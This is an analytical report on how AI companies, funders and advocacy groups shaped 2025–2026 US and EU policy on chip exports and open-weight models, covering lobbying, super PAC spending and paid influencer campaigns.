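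Nvidia made its sharpest turn on 30 November, when it required cloud companies outside the United States to install its location-checking software. The change clearly followed political events. Huang resigned on 12 November. Five days later the Commerce Department announced new limits on shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring Huang back, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). He was back within a week. The Commerce rules took effect on 19 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Huang and Tim Teter faced questions from Congress from 1 to 3 December.

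The same announcement included a second, less noticed change. In July Nvidia had warned that the proposed limits on overseas data centres could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard. On 30 November it said it would apply the new remote access rules worldwide, and it supported legislation to give them a firmer legal basis, TechRadar reports. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, writes that the changes affect Nvidia's own partners in Southeast Asia, including an Illinois company that had set up its regional base in Malaysia.

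Supporting limits on sales to China cost Nvidia almost nothing by then, because it had already removed Chinese data centres from its forecast. Accepting the rules for Southeast Asia did mean giving up revenue. That may still have served Nvidia's longer-term interest, since a company under investigation has good reason to offer to run its own checks before Congress imposes stricter ones. The change in Nvidia's incentives in November came from political risk, since its customers were much the same as in October.

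Huang's testimony on 3 December shows how hard it can be to tell whether a position has changed. He told senators that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and "hired dozens of lobbyists in this town" to fight that idea. Huang replied that he didn't recall calling the bill "detrimental" and didn't know its details, Eastland reports.

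Banks's figure is close to Nvidia's total reported lobbying spending for 2025, so it overstates what the company spent on his bill. But he was right about the contradiction. Huang told reporters in December 2025 that Americans should get the best chips first, while Nvidia was working to defeat a bill that would have required this. Huang's general principle had not changed in a year, but a senator could not have used it to predict how Nvidia would act on a particular bill.

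### What studies of public comments measured

Several researchers have tried to compare the positions of many companies at once. Most drew on the 10,068 responses to the White House's early 2025 request for comments on its AI Action Plan.

Carvão and colleagues used a language model to sort all the comments by type of author and by outlook, with up to two outlooks per comment from a list of six, such as "Accelerationist", "Open AI Innovator" and "Safety Advocate". They first tried two models, which gave the same type of author about 99 per cent of the time and the same outlook about 85 per cent of the time. They then used the cheaper one, discarded 485 comments as off-topic or too vague, and corrected a few errors by hand. That left 16 comments from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from everyone else. They also read 45 submissions closely.

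They found that companies disagreed and that their positions "vary by business model, size, and perceived strategic advantage". Meta opposed export controls on open weights, Anthropic wanted some controls on weights, and OpenAI asked for policy that allows both open and closed models. The link between business and position is clearest in the more routine requests. Intel recommended security features built into chips, Amazon asked for power lines and faster permits for data centres, and investors in start-ups opposed making developers liable for harm others do with their products. Microsoft promoted AI for the classified systems it helps supply.

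The study supports the idea that companies ask for what suits them, but it didn't measure revenue, so it couldn't test how often they do. Its categories also make it hard to distinguish positions in the disputes over weights and chips. The researchers told the model to label any comment that stressed American leadership in international competition a "National Security Hawk". Meta, which wanted to export open models, and Anthropic, which wanted restrictions, both appear under that heading. Nvidia and AMD are not among the 16 large companies, and the instructions put every other technology company under "Small Tech", so any comment from either chipmaker would have been grouped with those from start-ups. The study is a working paper that hadn't been formally reviewed.

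The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, counted requests in the same comments instead of outlooks. According to its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), about 93 per cent of the responses came from individuals, and most of those were short complaints about AI and copyright. This is one reason to be careful with the Harvard study's "civil society" group, which combines these individuals with universities, trade associations and banks.

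IFP identified 721 organisations likely to have made substantive proposals and used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from them. Only 194 (about 4 per cent) concerned export controls, and 156 (about 3 per cent) concerned open-source AI. Most of the export recommendations were for stronger or more effective controls, including chip location features and checks on cloud customers. Others were for faster licences for trusted partners or a review of how the diffusion rule ranked countries.

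IFP found that developers of leading models concentrated on infrastructure, global engagement and deregulation, and tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Think tanks wrote more about security and export controls. A table of positions can't capture these omissions, because a company that stays silent about a subject has no position to score, even though silence can serve its interests just as well as signing a letter. The published analysis gives results by type of organisation, so it can't show whether, for example, Microsoft's requests followed its revenue more closely than Meta's.

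Another way to look for corporate influence is to count the sources commenters cite. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, from ten agencies. They removed very short submissions, mass mailings and attachments, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and tested it against 101 documents they had marked up by hand.

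The study looked for information capture, in which companies gain control over regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. Business commenters didn't do this. They cited less evidence overall than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. All the groups cited their own work, but a small cluster of organisations accounted for more than half of the self-citations.

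Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture. The limit to public comments matters because companies that can call the Commerce Secretary have less need to cite evidence in them. The study also covers only proposals to which the government later responded, and it measures how commenters argue, so it doesn't show whether their conclusions match their interests.

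A study led by the University of Edinburgh has a similar limit. It identified 27 patterns of what the researchers call corporate capture in news coverage of major international AI events, according to the university's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. These patterns are methods, and a company can use any of them to support a policy that costs it money. Researchers who look only for influence by companies also won't learn how often advocacy groups use the same methods.

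None of these studies pairs each company's sources of revenue with its position on a particular rule. A better test would fix the revenue categories before anyone read the comments and have people score each position without knowing which company wrote it. It would also include companies that did not comment, and check whether revenue predicts positions better than simpler guesses do, such as that every company will oppose rules that bind its own products. Researchers could then repeat the test after a change like Nvidia's loss of its Chinese data-centre sales, to see whether companies' positions changed with their revenue and how long that took.

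## Are the advocates independent of their funders?

Think tanks, non-profits and online commentators mostly have no AI product to sell, so their opponents look at who funds them. Nvidia has popularised the word "doomers" for supporters of chip controls, linking them to effective altruism, a movement whose donors worry about AI catastrophe. Representative Brian Mast directed a similar charge at Nvidia, accusing Jensen Huang and his "paid minions" of fighting to sell chips to Chinese military companies, as the Daily Caller News Foundation (2026) reported.

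People who call an advocate "bought" can mean different things. The funder may have picked someone who already agreed with it, which gives the advocate's view more reach but doesn't change it. It may have changed what the advocate said, which would make their support nearly worthless as evidence. Or it may have hidden its role, so readers couldn't take it into account. Grant databases and election filings can show who paid. Showing that money changed someone's view requires further evidence, such as a record of what they said before the payment or an instruction from the funder.

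### Moskovitz's grants and the Horizon fellows

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its public grants database lists $55 million in 2019 to found Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It has also funded three groups that supplied much of the evidence on smuggling and location checks: the Center for a New American Security, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Epoch AI. Another recipient is the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm endorsed the Chip Security Act.

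The foundation funds work on AI risk because it thinks the risk is serious, so it clearly picks people who share its concerns. It didn't hide these grants, although someone reading a single think-tank paper might never look them up. The evidence that it changed what grantees found is much weaker. Epoch gave a wide range for smuggled chips and was open about its weak evidence, which a group whose job was to alarm Congress would not do. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, which shares a funder with Epoch, left the range out.

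EleutherAI is a better test because its position on open weights is public. Open Philanthropy gave it a grant in 2023 to study how models work internally, and EleutherAI signed the industry letter against premature restrictions on open weights in 2026. The grant paid for research, not lobbying, so the foundation may not have cared what EleutherAI thought about releasing weights. But the example shows that a group could take the foundation's money and still oppose such restrictions.

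A large funder can still shape a debate without changing anyone's mind. If one foundation pays for many of the studies on chip smuggling, and few people pay for independent studies of how much export controls cost American firms, Congress will see more careful work on smuggling. On costs, lawmakers will have little besides the industry's own estimates, which they have reason to distrust.

Critics also point to personal and financial ties with Anthropic. Moskovitz, who founded Open Philanthropy, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, who used to help run the foundation, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. Both men therefore have a stake in Anthropic's success. This doesn't show that a grantee wrote anything to suit the company, and Open Philanthropy had been funding work on AI risk for years before Anthropic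 existed.

The fellowships raise a sharper problem because fellows work inside the government. Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy funded, was paying the salaries of fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, some of whom worked on AI policy. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Critics worried that the fellows would lead lawmakers to focus on distant catastrophes and to support licensing rules that could benefit OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices direct the fellows' work.

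Politico showed who paid the fellows and where they worked, but not that Horizon told any of them what to recommend. Outside groups have long paid for fellows in Congress, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which has placed scientists there since 1973. But an aide who drafts hearing questions can influence a bill without any instruction from the funder, and voters can't easily find out who pays that aide.

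Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants the government to oversee AI developers, can keep its donors private because of its tax status. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, also co-founded Public First, an election network that Anthropic helps fund. This documented overlap in leadership doesn't show what Anthropic gave Americans for Responsible Innovation, if anything. Carson was also campaigning for AI rules before Public First existed.

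### Groups that companies fund

Meta's best-known group is the American Edge Project. In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, confirmed that it was helping to set up the organisation, which opposed stricter regulation of American technology companies and recruited small-business groups as partners. The Washington Post later traced the only contribution on the group's first tax return, $4 million, to Facebook. The group has since promoted American open-source AI as a counter to China.

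Facebook didn't deny its role, but people who saw the campaign through a small-business partner may not have known about it. This arrangement comes closer to hiding a funder than Coefficient Giving's public database does. It is harder to say that Meta changed the partners' views, because a shop owner who relies on Facebook ads has her own reasons to oppose rules that would make them more expensive.

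Chip companies mostly fund trade associations, which their members are supposed to direct, so the question for these groups is whether one member has too much influence. The most direct allegation that a funder changed what a group said comes from the former official who told CBS News that Nvidia edited the Semiconductor Industry Association's statements. Drafts showing who deleted what would settle the matter, but none is public.

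### The 2026 election networks

Super PACs have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, so the election money is easier to trace. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to filings described in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave another $25 million. Leading the Future sends money to Think Big, which supports or opposes Democrats, and to American Mission, which supports Republicans.

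NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts the network's announced commitments at $140 million, but the three committees had raised $75.8 million by July, according to a tracker by Molly White's Citation Needed. Three people therefore supplied nearly all of the money raised. The network spent at least $54 million over the cycle and had a little more than $20 million left, or about $74 million in total, which suggests that it raised little after July.

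Public First launched a few months after Leading the Future, to oppose it. Much of its money goes through Public First Action, a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. The network also has separate super PACs for Democratic and Republican candidates. Anthropic disclosed its gifts voluntarily. In a statement of 21 July, Anthropic (2026) put its total at $40 million and barred Public First Action from using the money to influence any candidate's election. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

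This condition keeps Anthropic's money from paying for election advertisements, but the money can still increase election spending by freeing up other donations. Suppose a non-profit plans to spend $40 million on public education and $60 million on elections, and other donors have given it $60 million. Without Anthropic, it would have to cut one programme or both. If Anthropic gives $40 million for education, the non-profit can spend all of the other donors' money on elections.

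Public First's reported figures are roughly consistent with this example. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group said on 30 June it had raised more than $80 million, including Anthropic's first $20 million. Other donors had therefore given more than $60 million, and the group later said it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. It could have honoured Anthropic's condition by raising a few million more from other donors. On these figures, Anthropic supplied at most about 40 per cent of the total, while Citation Needed describes the network as "funded chiefly" by the company.

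Most of the other donors are unknown. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous online tracker, counted $30 million from undisclosed sources in Public First Action by June. The super PACs had reported raising only $9.2 million in the filings Citation Needed used, although they had already spent $20.8 million. Some of that gap is due to timing, because committees must report spending on a race within a day or two when an election is near, but donations appear weeks or months later. Leading the Future also has a non-profit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors either.

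Meta spent much less than it announced. It planned to put $45 million into a committee called the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into one in California, both for state races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). By June both committees were dormant, and Meta's committees for Texas and Illinois had spent $1.9 million. Nvidia had no political action committee of its own.

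| | Leading the Future | Public First | Meta's committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman, $25 million each | Anthropic, $40 million, barred from election use | Meta |
| Announced or raised | $140 million announced, $75.8 million raised by July | More than $80 million raised by 30 June | $65 million announced for two committees |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count | $1.9 million by June |
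| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 | – |
| Non-profit that needn't name donors | Build American AI | Public First Action | – |

The two networks' spending adds up to about $117 million. Citation Needed's tracker, which covers House and Senate races, counted only $79 million, Stan reports. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the Florida governor's race, but state races that small don't explain a $38 million gap. Some of Public First's total may be advertising by its non-profit that didn't count as election spending in federal filings. NDTV Profit gives no breakdown.

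Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts total gifts from AI developers and a few wealthy individuals, including Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman, at more than $180 million. The study treats the donors as a single industry drowning out ordinary voters. The total is a reasonable measure of how much AI money reached politics, but a misleading measure of how hard the industry pushed in one direction, because Anthropic and Brockman funded opposing campaigns.

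Their biggest fight was the June primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so their views on the subject weren't far apart. Sledge, using election commission records, puts the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million on all primaries.

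Leading the Future won more of its races, but mostly in safe seats, which received most of the roughly $10 million it spent on the general election. Five days before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two of its committees spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

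Bores, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado had all worked on state AI laws before Public First existed, so it was backing people who already agreed with it. Wiener and Rutinel won seats in the House. Many of Leading the Future's candidates, by contrast, had little record on AI, so backing them looks more like an attempt to gain access or goodwill than a reward for past votes. Whether it gained either won't be clear until the new Congress has held some votes.

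### Did the advertisements mention chips or open weights?

The Los Angeles Times reported in February that Leading the Future planned advertisements on subjects such as economic opportunity and immigration, even if that meant never mentioning AI. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, took the same approach in 2024, and the two networks share a strategist. Such advertisements can help elect candidates who favour a donor's policy without voters learning what the donor wants.

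The donors' stated aims are more informative than the advertisements. Leading the Future's main goal is for Congress to override state AI laws, and its affiliated non-profit urged Congress to adopt a White House plan to do that, according to Common Dreams. This is relevant to open weights because much of the dispute over them takes place in the states, but neither chips nor open weights is the network's main subject. Public First Action's priorities included export controls on AI chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Anthropic's announcement of its July gift includes its usual requests on chips and distillation, but no request for limits on open weights.

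This evidence doesn't show that Public First's advertisements discussed chips. Trackers such as Citation Needed's classify the spending by race, party and whether it supported or opposed a candidate, not by what the advertisements said. NDTV Profit's account of the results covers both networks' largest races but describes no advertisement about chips or open weights. The 2026 election spending is therefore good evidence of a fight over whether states may regulate AI, but not of one over chip exports or open models.

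Another gap concerns the companies that made and placed the advertisements. A formal complaint accuses Think Big and American Mission of sending more than 90 per cent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence. The donors' names are in the filings, but if the allegation is true, it would be hard to find out which firm made an advertisement or who else that firm works for.

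### Paid posts about American and Chinese AI

Build American AI, the non-profit affiliated with Leading the Future, also paid social media influencers. In April 2026, two who usually post about family life, one of them with 412,000 followers, said it was important to build AI in the United States. They labelled the posts as advertisements but didn't name the sponsor, according to a WIRED report carried by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies. The campaign then moved from these cheerful posts to warnings about Chinese AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

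This is the clearest case of a hidden funder on either side. Followers knew that someone had paid, but not that the money came from a political network whose largest donors were AI investors and an OpenAI executive. The money also probably changed what the influencers said, since people who post about children's sports rarely discuss industrial policy. WIRED asked both for comment, and neither replied.

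The warnings about China are in tension with a campaign for open weights by some of the same people. Andreessen Horowitz signed the July letter on open weights, but an advertisement that frames Chinese AI as a threat could also persuade people to support a ban on Chinese open models. The firm's founders may see no contradiction in promoting American models while defending open ones.

### The posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act

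On 15 January 2026, the day after Trump formally approved Nvidia's H200 sales to China, conservative accounts on X began attacking Mast's bill, which had drawn little attention since its introduction in December. About a dozen accounts, several with more than a million followers, posted similar messages within 27 hours. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, an investigation by the Midas Project, compared the wording of the posts. The Midas Project is a watchdog group that took no position on the bill.

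Eight accounts wrote about winning or losing the "AI race", and seven said the bill would strip Trump of power. People who share a political outlook could easily choose these common phrases independently, but other matches are harder to explain. Two accounts blamed "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two misspelled "AI" with a lowercase L in place of the capital I, which suggests that they copied from the same text. Several posts said Democrats were behind the bill, although all its sponsors at the time were Republicans. Microsoft and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, had endorsed it.

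The posts with the misspelling appeared about three hours apart, so one author could have copied the other. But the rest of their wording differs, so shared talking points are a better explanation. People in politics often circulate talking points without paying anyone, and Model Republic says the authors may have shared these freely.

The argument that influencers were paid to attack Mast's bill rests on past behaviour. In 2025 the journalist Nick Sortor reported that the public relations company Influenceable had paid conservative influencers $1,000 or more per post to defend the use of food stamps for soda. The Texas Tribune (2023) found that the company recruited young influencers to promote films and political campaigns without disclosing the relationship. Several accounts that attacked Mast's bill seem to have taken part in earlier Influenceable campaigns. A dozen posts at $1,000 each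 would cost $12,000, which could easily go unnoticed in the budget of any company affected by the bill.

But nobody has produced a contract or an invoice for the January posts, and no participant has admitted to being paid for them. Model Republic says it doesn't know whether Influenceable was involved. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, also says there is no direct evidence of a paid campaign. Nvidia, Influenceable and the nine accounts that Model Republic could reach did not reply to its questions. Laura Loomer, one of the best-known critics of the bill, has strongly denied that anyone pays her for her posts.

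Mast treated the similarities as proof, writing that the influencers had copied Nvidia's talking points so closely that they "made the same spelling error". Nvidia publicly opposed the bill, and its spokesman, John Rizzo, told Axios (2026) that the administration's critics were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors". His statement addressed the policy argument but not who wrote the posts. Nvidia had an obvious motive, but so did anyone in the White House who wanted to protect Trump's new policy.

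The next month a group of right-wing accounts attacked a Florida bill to regulate large data centres, again with similar wording and within 27 hours. In Johnston, *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, the Midas Project's founder writes that the January evidence had pointed to a paid operation, probably by Influenceable. The original investigation was less firm, and had left open the possibility that nobody organised the posts. The Florida episode makes an organiser more likely, but it also makes it less certain that Nvidia was the client, because data-centre developers had a more direct stake in the Florida bill.

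The influencers who posted in January may have been hiding a payment, or may have been repeating a friend's memo. Either way, their posts are weak evidence of conservative opposition, because a dozen people working from one text did not reach their conclusions independently.

### People who broke with their backers

The clearest break with donors so far involved a candidate backed by Leading the Future. The network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, but he endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after winning. This is less of a break because the network says it wants a national framework, though its donors may have had a weaker one in mind.

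Some of the donors also backed away. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after the Bores race, when many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, an investor and the only Democratic donor the network had named, distanced himself in October, saying through a spokesman that he wouldn't give again. Sam Altman, Brockman's colleague, said that month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, according to Stan. Andreessen and Horowitz kept spending. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* (2026) reports from the December filings that each gave $2.5 million to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc.

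Nathan Calvin of Encode attacked Anthropic's draft safety bill, which is evidence against the idea that safety groups speak for the company. But it isn't an example of a grantee defying a funder, because Anthropic's announced political gifts went to Public First Action, not Encode.

Public First Action would be a better test. In February, its priorities included opposing federal limits on state AI laws unless Congress passed a strong national standard. Anthropic's draft would have overridden several kinds of state law in exchange for a standard that critics considered weak. If the critics were right, the draft conflicted with the priorities of a group that Anthropic had given $40 million. The candidates Public First helped to elect will have to decide whether to accept a similar trade when the new Congress takes up federal AI rules, and some of them wrote the state laws that such rules could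 override.

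## How far lobbying decided the open-weight fights

Since 2023, officials in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento have considered rules that would have made it harder to publish a model's weights, and none has banned publishing them. Companies that make or use open models lobbied against such rules each time. But officials may already have agreed with the companies, or may have thought the evidence for limits was too weak. The timing of each decision and the lobbyists' demands that officials rejected help distinguish the influence of lobbying from these other explanations.

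### Mistral and the EU's AI Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a version of the AI Act that would have required developers of "foundation models", the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, to assess and reduce risks before putting a model on the market. It exempted most open-source software components but not foundation models, so a start-up that gave its weights away would have had much the same duties as OpenAI.

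Mistral, founded in Paris in April 2023, became the best-known opponent of the rules for foundation models proposed for the EU's AI Act. Cédric O, an adviser and shareholder who had been France's digital minister until 2022, warned that the act could kill the company. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that Europe should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, made a similar case in Berlin. In November the French, German and Italian governments circulated a joint paper that rejected binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for the act, said Mistral was defending its business, not the public interest.

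The three governments did not get their main demand in the December 2023 deal, because the final act imposes binding duties on every developer of a general-purpose model. Developers who publish their weights under a free licence do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or guidance for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Outsiders thought GPT-4 had exceeded that threshold, but nothing Mistral had published was near it.

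Mistral's lobbying only partly explains the exemption. The company had wanted to free all models from binding rules, whereas GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and three other organisations had asked in July for lighter duties on open-source developers, which is closer to what the negotiators adopted. The governments also had their own reason to resist binding rules. Days after the deal, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. That fear of industrial decline, which was about American companies at least as much as Chinese ones, probably had the most influence. Mistral was a promising company for the French government to protect, and it had a former minister to explain its needs. The security argument had less influence overall, but it is why the strongest open models get no exemption.

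In February 2024 Mistral released its best model as a closed one and announced a partnership with Microsoft. This annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard the company argue for European independence. In July 2025 Mistral agreed to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act, while Meta refused.

### The US consultation of 2024

In an October 2023 executive order, President Joe Biden told the Commerce Department to consult on models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within Commerce, asked for comments in February 2024 and received more than 300. Anthropic's position in the table comes from an essay on testing that it published two days before the comment deadline.

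| Company | Its models in March 2024 | Its position |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Open Llama models | Openness improves safety and competition, and officials should judge only the risk a release adds |
| Microsoft | Small open models, and a large stake in OpenAI | Support open release, with a risk assessment first |
| Google | Closed Gemini, smaller open Gemma | Support open release, with extra care because nobody can undo it |
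| OpenAI | Closed GPT-4, some older open models | Both kinds have a place, but developers should test the strongest models for what users could turn them into |
| Anthropic | Closed only | Most models are safe to publish, but the strongest need tests, and openness may have to give way if they prove dangerous |

The companies with more closed models attached more conditions, as the revenue rule predicts, but none of the five asked the government to stop anyone from publishing the models that existed then. Mozilla, the Center for Democracy & Technology and a group of academics also defended openness, so officials heard the same advice from people with no commercial interest.

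In July 2024 NTIA advised against restricting the weights of current models. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence on risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them. Like Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, it assessed marginal risk.

The evidence at the time supported this caution. In a RAND exercise published that January, teams planning a mock biological attack with a chatbot and the internet did not produce measurably better plans than teams with the internet alone. OpenAI ran a similar experiment with 100 biology experts and students and found gains too small to distinguish from chance. Neither result is much evidence about models two years newer.

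The state of the security evidence therefore seems to have decided this case more than company lobbying did, since the companies didn't disagree about the immediate question. China was a concern but not yet the main argument. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the strongest closed models under export control as part of its diffusion rule and exempted published weights. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI that month, and his July AI Action Plan encouraged American open models as a way to beat China.

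### SB 1047 in California

Scott Wiener, whom Public First later helped elect to Congress, introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down. They could have been taken to court if they failed to take precautions and the model contributed to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

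The bill's opponents included Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Meta, Google, OpenAI and several trade associations. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had co-founded a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, also opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress. One of them, Nancy Pelosi, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Dan Hendrycks, a supporter, directed the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored the bill, and held a stake in a company that tested AI models for safety. He gave up the stake after critics pointed out that he might profit.

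Some of the opponents' claims about open-source developers were misleading. Y Combinator and the start-ups that signed its letter said developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The bill's criminal penalty was for perjury, so it applied to developers who lied to the state about their safety work. Li and others warned that a compulsory "kill switch" would make open release impossible, but Wiener had amended the bill so that developers needed to shut down only the copies they controlled.

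A better-founded complaint was that, under the amended bill, a developer stayed responsible for modified versions of its model unless someone else had spent at least $10 million on the modification. If a stranger spent $1 million training the safeguards out of a Meta model and then used it in an attack, Meta might have had to show in court that it had taken reasonable care before release. That would have been a serious burden for a company that can't see who has its weights. Meta's largest model at the time, Llama 3.1, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, or 38 per cent of the bill's threshold, so the burden would have applied only to later models.

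The amendments of August 2024 met many of the objections, and California's next attempt, SB 53, asked for much less.

| | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar ability | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year |
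| Checks | Yearly certificate under penalty of perjury | Yearly outside audit from 2026, no perjury | Published safety framework, no compulsory audit |
| Shutdown | Required | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
| Modified versions | Developer mostly responsible | Developer responsible below $10 million of modification | No such rule |
| Kept throughout | Whistleblower protection, plans for a public computing cluster | The same | The same |

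In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener removed the new regulator and focused on penalties for actual harm. After he adopted much of this, the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it said it wasn't certain. OpenAI opposed the amended bill, arguing that frontier safety was a federal matter and that state rules could drive engineers out of California. Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies supported it.

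The legislature passed the bill comfortably, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that it regulated models by size and could give the public false confidence, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. His objection was almost the opposite of the opponents' complaint that the bill would cover too many developers. But 12 days earlier he had told a technology conference that he worried about a "chilling effect", particularly on open source, so he had clearly heard the campaign's argument.

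Lobbying carried more weight in California than in Brussels or Washington. Legislators heard the same arguments and passed the bill anyway, so its opponents had only Governor Newsom left to persuade, and he was proud that his state housed 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom accepted that the risks were real, and competition with China was a secondary theme. He then appointed Li to help lead a study, whose recommendations shaped SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. SB 53 allows a developer to publish the weights of even the largest model if it has published its safety framework and reported on the model's risks.

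### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Two years later the question was whether Americans should be allowed to use models from China. Moonshot had promised to publish Kimi K3's full weights on 27 July 2026, so outsiders couldn't yet check most of its claims during the most heated week of the debate.

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and described a platform built to switch between access methods and avoid detection. He also said the company had obtained restricted Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering sanctions and a trade blacklisting, according to AsiaOne's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The Chinese embassy called Kratsios's comments unfounded.

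Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) noted that Kratsios published no evidence. Hamit's *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (2026) reported that some experts doubted Fable could be K3's main source because the two models came out so close together. Moonshot may still have learned from older models. In February, Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and attributed more than 3.4 million of them to Moonshot. OpenAI gave lawmakers a similar warning about DeepSeek that month. The closed developers had therefore been lobbying for action on distillation for months when the White House adopted their complaint.

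They were less visibly involved in the idea of a ban. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he had not taken part in any talks with the administration about one, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, which appears to reproduce a CNBC report. Start-ups still suspected that their suppliers would benefit. Suhail Doshi, a member of the Little Tech Association, told Politico that a ban would make hundreds of companies close at once and "would be great for Anthropic".

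The public campaign is weak evidence that lobbying stopped a ban. The association's letter went out on 22 July and the industry letter two days later. Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban* cites Politico's anonymous sources, who said that senior officials had discussed the matter on Monday night, 20 July, and had not seriously considered an outright ban. If so, the letters came too late to change that decision. Lobbying could still have mattered, because companies may have called officials before the Monday meeting, and officials who spoke after the backlash had a reason to play down what they had been considering.

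### The August testing exemption

In June Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme in which the government tests advanced models before release. On 4 August officials described the rules to AI companies in a closed meeting, and later reports seemed to disagree about who was exempt.

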